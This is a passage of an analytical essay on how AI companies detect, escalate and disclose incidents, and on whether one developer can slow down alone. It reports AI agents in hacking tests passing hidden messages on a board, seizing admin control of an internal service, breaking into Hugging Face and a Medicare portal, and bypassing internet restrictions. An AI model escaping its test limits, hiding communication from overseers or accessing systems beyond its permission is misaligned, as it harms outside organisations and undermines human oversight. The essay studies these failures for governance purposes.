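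That advice may have seemed reasonable. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, so the staff may have expected signs of hacking. But the agents were active in OpenAI's own network, beyond the limits of the test. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, the on-call staff could have recommended stopping the test or asked senior security and safety staff to decide.

### The restart on 7 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Responders investigated an alert the next day and found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

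The rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. The team in May and the responders in June had both seen the board, but the leaders handling the incident did not know about it or understand why communication between agents mattered.

Nobody put these signs together, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose 1% of tests are getting out of control, and each of three signs (the May sighting, the June alert and the July takeover) is five times as likely in such a test as in a normal one. If the signs are independent, someone who knows of all three should put the chance that the test is getting out of control at about 56%. Someone who knows of only one should put it at about 5%, which might not seem enough to stop an expensive test.

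The restart deserved more scrutiny than a routine repair because OpenAI was about to resume hacking tests days after its agents had taken over one of its own systems. The incident leaders could have asked the Safety Advisory Group or senior executives to approve the restart, but OpenAI has not said who approved it or whether the group was told beforehand. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests that its existing rules were not clear enough.

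### How OpenAI learned of its own attack

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and continued until 13 July. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack. According to a Reuters account in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and somebody had alerted the FBI.

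Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it suspected an AI agent acting on its own, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI's responders had found that agents had taken over an internal service. Any of them who read Hugging Face's announcement could have asked whether the attacker was one of OpenAI's agents.

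OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests within six hours. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company and contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the attack on its own systems. Nine days after the break-in began, the two companies realized they were investigating the same incident.

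OpenAI announced its role on 21 July but did not mention the warning signs from May and June until a conference talk on 5 August. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) noted that the company had not put this information in a blog post or written report. OpenAI did so three weeks later.

### When the Safety and Security Committee was told

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the SSC on the controls it was introducing, so the committee knew of the incident by then. Three days later, a spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the company's review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

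OpenAI has not given the date of the first briefing. Not For Private Gain says it is not publicly known whether the SSC heard about the earlier containment failures. If the committee first learned of them on 21 July, that was about eight weeks after an OpenAI team saw the message board. On 12 May, the day an agent posted the first message, Kolter testified about the committee's two formal delays, so his testimony could not cover how it dealt with this incident.

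The SSC may have heard late because of how OpenAI organized its briefings. An internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the hacking, so a briefing about upcoming releases might not have mentioned the prototype. The committee could have asked for a report whenever agents escaped their limits, but it is unclear whether it did.

In July, OpenAI's directors probably faced little legal risk under Delaware's oversight duty, because OpenAI, unlike Blue Bell, had a safety committee. But they now know that agents can escape a test and that staff may not pass on the warning. If they do nothing and another incident occurs, a stockholder could argue that they knowingly ignored a danger.

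OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, access to its records but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore left out the decisions made in May, June and early July, before the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs. The SSC could ask METR to examine those weeks too, which would be more convincing than the company's assessment of itself.

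Employees could also tell directors what management has left out, but they have to believe it is safe. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, said managers told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and denied punishing them for raising safety concerns.

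On 8 October the three published a letter warning that their dismissals had frightened former colleagues. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) says they addressed it to the SSC, while KJZZ says it went to OpenAI's safety leadership. Outsiders cannot tell whose account of the dismissals is right. The SSC could ask to see the evidence, and has reason to, because employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to report the next danger.

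### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, between the first sightings of the message board and the alert of 27 June, another OpenAI agent gained access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare site. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

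OpenAI discovered the breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search the records of billions of earlier agent runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, at least 29 days later, by emailing a public address for security tips.

OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologized at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information," as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said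 OpenAI would now notify affected organizations immediately and was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

A wish to be thorough does not fully explain the delay, since in July OpenAI had published preliminary findings about Hugging Face one day after discovering its own role. The main difference may be that Hugging Face already knew about the attack and was close to identifying the attacker, while the Australian government knew nothing. A company can more easily delay a warning when the victim hasn't noticed the attack, which is also when the victim most needs one.

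The Australian government was also slow to escalate the warning. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not see the email until the afternoon of 11 September. The prime minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. These officials had no financial stake in OpenAI, so a profit motive cannot be the only reason warnings are delayed.

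### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, dating back to April, in which its models had entered other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Not For Private Gain, the models could do this because they had accidentally been left in an environment that was not sealed off.

Between 91 and 120 days passed from the first breach to the announcement, depending on when in April the breach happened. That is longer than the 84 days in the Medicare case, but the total does not show whether the delay was in detection or disclosure. If Anthropic found the breaches in late July, it was slow to detect them but quick to disclose them. If staff knew in April, the company was slow to tell the public. To judge the company's governance, outsiders would need to know when staff recognized each breach and when they told the directors and the trustees.

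### Detection, escalation and disclosure

OpenAI failed to detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, and it missed the Medicare breach for weeks. Its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, did not run on the hacking tests. OpenAI has since extended them to these tests and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from the incident.

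Even if the estimate is right, better monitoring would have given OpenAI less notice than its staff already had. They knew about the message board two weeks before the attack, and one team had seen it more than six weeks before it. The failures in May, on 27 June and before the restart were therefore mainly failures to escalate.

One of OpenAI's new rules addresses this. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had classed the 27 June alert as severe, this rule would probably have stopped the test, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. The rule will also interrupt some harmless tests, but losing a few hours does much less harm than an attack on another company.

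OpenAI's description of its new response plan does not mention telling directors. The plan could require staff to inform the SSC within a day whenever agents seriously breach their limits, and again before anyone restarts the test. Part-time directors could manage these reports if such breaches are rare. They should also know if breaches are too frequent for that.

OpenAI's security team already knew what had happened during the last four weeks of the Medicare delay, so the failure in that period was one of disclosure, which more monitoring would not have fixed. A reporting deadline would have helped if it ran from the day the company recognized the breach rather than from the end of its investigation. A 72-hour limit like New York's would have required OpenAI to tell Australia by 15 August. OpenAI would also have needed to contact someone who could act on the warning, because an email to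 a public inbox can meet a deadline and still go unread.

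## Whether one company can hold back alone

Directors who learn of a danger in time may still see no point in acting on it. In the example of the model with mixed test results, a rival will launch a comparable product in two weeks. If the rival's model is just as dangerous, waiting may lose the company customers without making anyone safer. Even a perfectly designed board has to answer this argument, because its design does not change what the rival does.

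### The argument in numbers

Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to go ahead with a new model or hold it back. All the numbers here are invented. The market is worth 100, and the companies split it evenly if they make the same choice. If only one goes ahead, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each company that goes ahead adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which would cost each company 100. The expected loss to each is therefore 10 if one goes ahead and 20 if both do.

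| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 70 |
| A goes ahead | A 70, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

A gains 20 by going ahead whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go ahead and get 30 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on how much of the catastrophe's harm A counts. If A puts the loss above 300, it does better by holding back even when B goes ahead. A board that considers only its company's value will probably put the loss below that figure, while one that counts everyone's lives, as OpenAI's must on safety questions, will put it far above. To justify a dangerous release, such a board must believe both that the rival would take the market and that its own restraint would do little to lower the risk.

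That belief is reasonable if the danger is the same whoever builds the system. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% whether one company goes ahead or both do, and a catastrophe lowers each company's payoff by 200. If B goes ahead, A gets −20 by holding back and 10 by going ahead too. But if B holds back, A gets 50 by also holding back and 40 by going ahead. Each company would hold back if it could be sure the other was doing so, so a reliable way to check would solve the problem.

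The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of such races from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on the inputs, both sides pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the follower races. A larger prize for the winner makes agreement harder. In the table, if going ahead alone were worth 200 instead of 80, A would break a joint pause unless it put the loss from a catastrophe above 1,500.

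### What a leader's pause can change

The prediction that a rival would build the system anyway may be wrong about the timing, so it is a strong argument against stopping for good but a weak one against a pause shorter than the company's lead. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei puts the leading American companies a few months apart at most and Chinese models generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If a company leads its closest rival by three months and pauses for six weeks, it still finishes first, and the system arrives six weeks later than it otherwise would. If the company never builds the system, the rival has it three months after the company would have.

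The rival's speed also depends partly on the leader. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field." A new model shows competitors what is possible and gives their investors a reason to pay for catching up. Rivals therefore do some of what they "would do anyway" because another company went first.

A pause can also give researchers time for safety work. Amodei thinks pausing for this reason made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous ones by studying them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that an extra year or two now, spent on getting models to behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk. A single six-week pause is about a ninth of a year, so it can provide only a small part of that time.

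A pause may do more good as a warning. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* imagines Anthropic holding back a dangerous model and losing perhaps $2 billion of its valuation a day, or about $120 billion over a two-month lead. A company that only wanted publicity could get it for much less, so governments and rivals would have good reason to take the danger seriously.

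Amodei also expects good practices to spread through competition for staff. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies soon become interested in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

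### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its stated reason concerned what happens when one developer pauses to put safety measures in place while others continue. In the table, the developer that pauses gets 10 and its rival gets 70. The public may lose too, if the most careful company falls behind and less careful ones set the pace.

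According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic must still "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it has a lead and cannot show that a catastrophic risk is contained. The delay lasts until it can show this or has used up its lead.

This rule is sensible for a company well ahead of its rivals, because its pause delays everyone. But the rule is weakest in a close race. If two companies are level, both can follow it without waiting, and both may release a dangerous model. The rule also requires someone to estimate the lead, and a company under pressure could easily conclude that its rivals are closer than they are.

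### What the companies held back in 2026

In the months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, both Anthropic and OpenAI held back work without any agreement that the other would do the same.

| What the company held back | Who announced or explained it | How long | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | Dario Amodei | February to June | Ended |
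| OpenAI: some training of models meant for release | The company, Sam Altman and its chief scientist | Two weeks | Ended |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | The company | Until 28 August | Ended |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | The company | Several weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI: training of its most advanced models | The company | From late September | Unclear |
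| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its head of safety systems | Planned for October | Shelved; OpenAI has released version 6.2 |
| Anthropic: start of its next large training run | Dario Amodei | At least six weeks | Continuing; start planned for January |

OpenAI's August pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company said its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research," but did not give a sum. The monitoring it added uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and this extra computing continues after the pause. Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, a research vice president at OpenAI, as saying in August that the company was "very far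 from everything running back to normal."

OpenAI also delayed Astra because of its hacking skills. The company told the White House beforehand, according to Axios, and began the release on 3 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company had restarted the largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller ones. It also reports that in a test based on the July attack, an earlier model tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own tests, and the company did not say how much of the improvement came from the delay.

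The new controls did not solve the problem. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The largest run had restarted 23 days earlier. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," Scripps News reports.

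A few days later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a case much like the mixed test results example. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized actions. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." By late November, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. These releases suggest that training has resumed, although OpenAI might have done most of the training for them before the pause.

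*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes Anthropic's summer measures but does not give their cost. The company's delay of its next large training run is more unusual because no incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights, the files that make up a trained model, from theft and to make the next model follow human intentions better. Mathur reports that the company has moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said he would extend the delay if necessary and called six weeks "very substantial in a race."

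### Who decided, and what it cost

No board is publicly known to have ordered any of these steps. The closest to an exception is an unnamed source's report that Anthropic's trustees encouraged the limited release of Mythos. OpenAI's August and September posts do not mention its Safety and Security Committee, although the company was briefing the committee at the time. The pauses are therefore evidence that executives sometimes hold back, but not that directors can make them do so.

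They also show that a company can hold back for weeks and still compete. OpenAI released Astra six days after restarting its largest run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, so its customers kept getting new products while the next training run was on hold. The longest delay may have set its developer back the most. Amodei wrote in October that by holding back Mythos, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

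Some of this restraint was in the companies' own interest. OpenAI had to repair systems its agents had broken out of, and Anthropic would want to protect its weights from thieves even if it cared only about profit. Neither company has tried pausing for a year solely for the public's sake, which would be a much harder test of restraint.

Tech Trenches, a critical blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. It still believes there was some delay, because in October the prospectus had disclosed one of "more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement, but this reaction is hard to interpret because investors already knew about most of the delay and index funds had to buy the stock that day.

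Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that after OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted tests and paused training environments of its own. It may have learned from OpenAI's pause, or it may only have been dealing with the break-ins by its own models that it had disclosed in July.

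### Attempts to slow down together

Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime," according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). By then an employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had drawn support from all the frontier AI companies. Axios noted that "pacing" was a milder word than "pausing" and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told his staff in early September that OpenAI might join a voluntary slowdown but that competitors could refuse.

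In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of agents would attempt. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Besides embedding outside evaluators, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He also wanted governments to seek a wider agreement that included China.

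Altman agreed. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not reduce the danger from models that companies use internally. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

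OpenAI and Anthropic could still gain something from slowing down without Meta and xAI. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the two dominate progress at the frontier. If so, a joint pause would delay the most capable systems until the next company caught up.

Any agreement would also need a measure of progress. Arms control treaties capped missiles, which satellites can count, but The New Indian Express points out that a data center training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. In November, OpenAI proposed tracking perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. Perplexity might show progress in the first stage of training, but a company could then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at hacking without lowering its perplexity.

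### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement to slow down may be illegal even if it makes everyone safer. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a deal to restrict output. If that is the deal's only purpose, it is illegal *per se*, meaning the court won't consider its benefits. The court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm only if the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project.

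Safety is a weak defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. Holland & Knight suggests that a court would view companies very differently if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable. But each company would still have to decide whether to wait when its rival might not.

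A company that pauses by itself does not break this law, because it has made no agreement, but according to the competition argument a solo pause is pointless. Restraint is most likely to work when companies agree to it together, and such an agreement could break the law. Congress could resolve this by exempting safety agreements or by limiting how fast every company may develop AI. Amodei has asked for government mediation or a waiver.

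The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that such rules would protect large companies from new competitors, but limiting only the most advanced models would give smaller companies time to catch up.

### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration has shown little interest in helping companies slow down. Within three days of Amodei's first essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax." He has also said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. In the payoff table, this view assigns an enormous value to going ahead alone, which makes cooperation hardest. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping described the proposal as a "Cold War playbook." The two governments have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it does not require anyone to slow down.

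A lead of six to 12 months over Chinese companies allows pauses of several weeks. It would not cover the extra year or two that Amodei would like, so his plan includes tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. If China slowed down too, the slowdown would not use up the lead, but each side would need to check that the other was complying.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a law that would let regulators block risky releases and even internal training. The law would also require every frontier AI company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period as an experiment, but it lasts only 14 days and exempts safety work. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait alone for about a fifth of the time it would accept if every company had to wait, which gives a rough idea of how much competition reduces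 caution.

### What Anthropic has promised to do alone

Anthropic said in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors," as quoted by Tech Trenches. thezvi interprets the company's position as accepting embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but considering other pacing measures useless unless the whole industry takes part. Anthropic also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if its models do not learn to improve their successors.

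On 19 November, the day trading began, Amodei made a broader promise that Anthropic would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe," Hindustan Times reports. He also said the company would not give in to business or political pressure, and he made no exception for cases where a rival was about to take the lead.

These statements are compatible if the prospectus is about slowing the industry's progress and the pledge is about particular models that Anthropic does not trust. They conflict if making a model safe takes longer than Anthropic's lead lasts. The Responsible Scaling Policy then no longer requires Anthropic to wait, but Amodei's pledge does. The pledge would be hard to enforce because American courts often find general assurances like this too vague for investors to sue over.

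Amodei wrote on 30 November that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable," but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that nobody could. A six-week delay is consistent with both the prospectus and the pledge, but if a rival releases a much stronger model in January and Anthropic's preparations still fall short of its own standard, the company will have to choose between the two.
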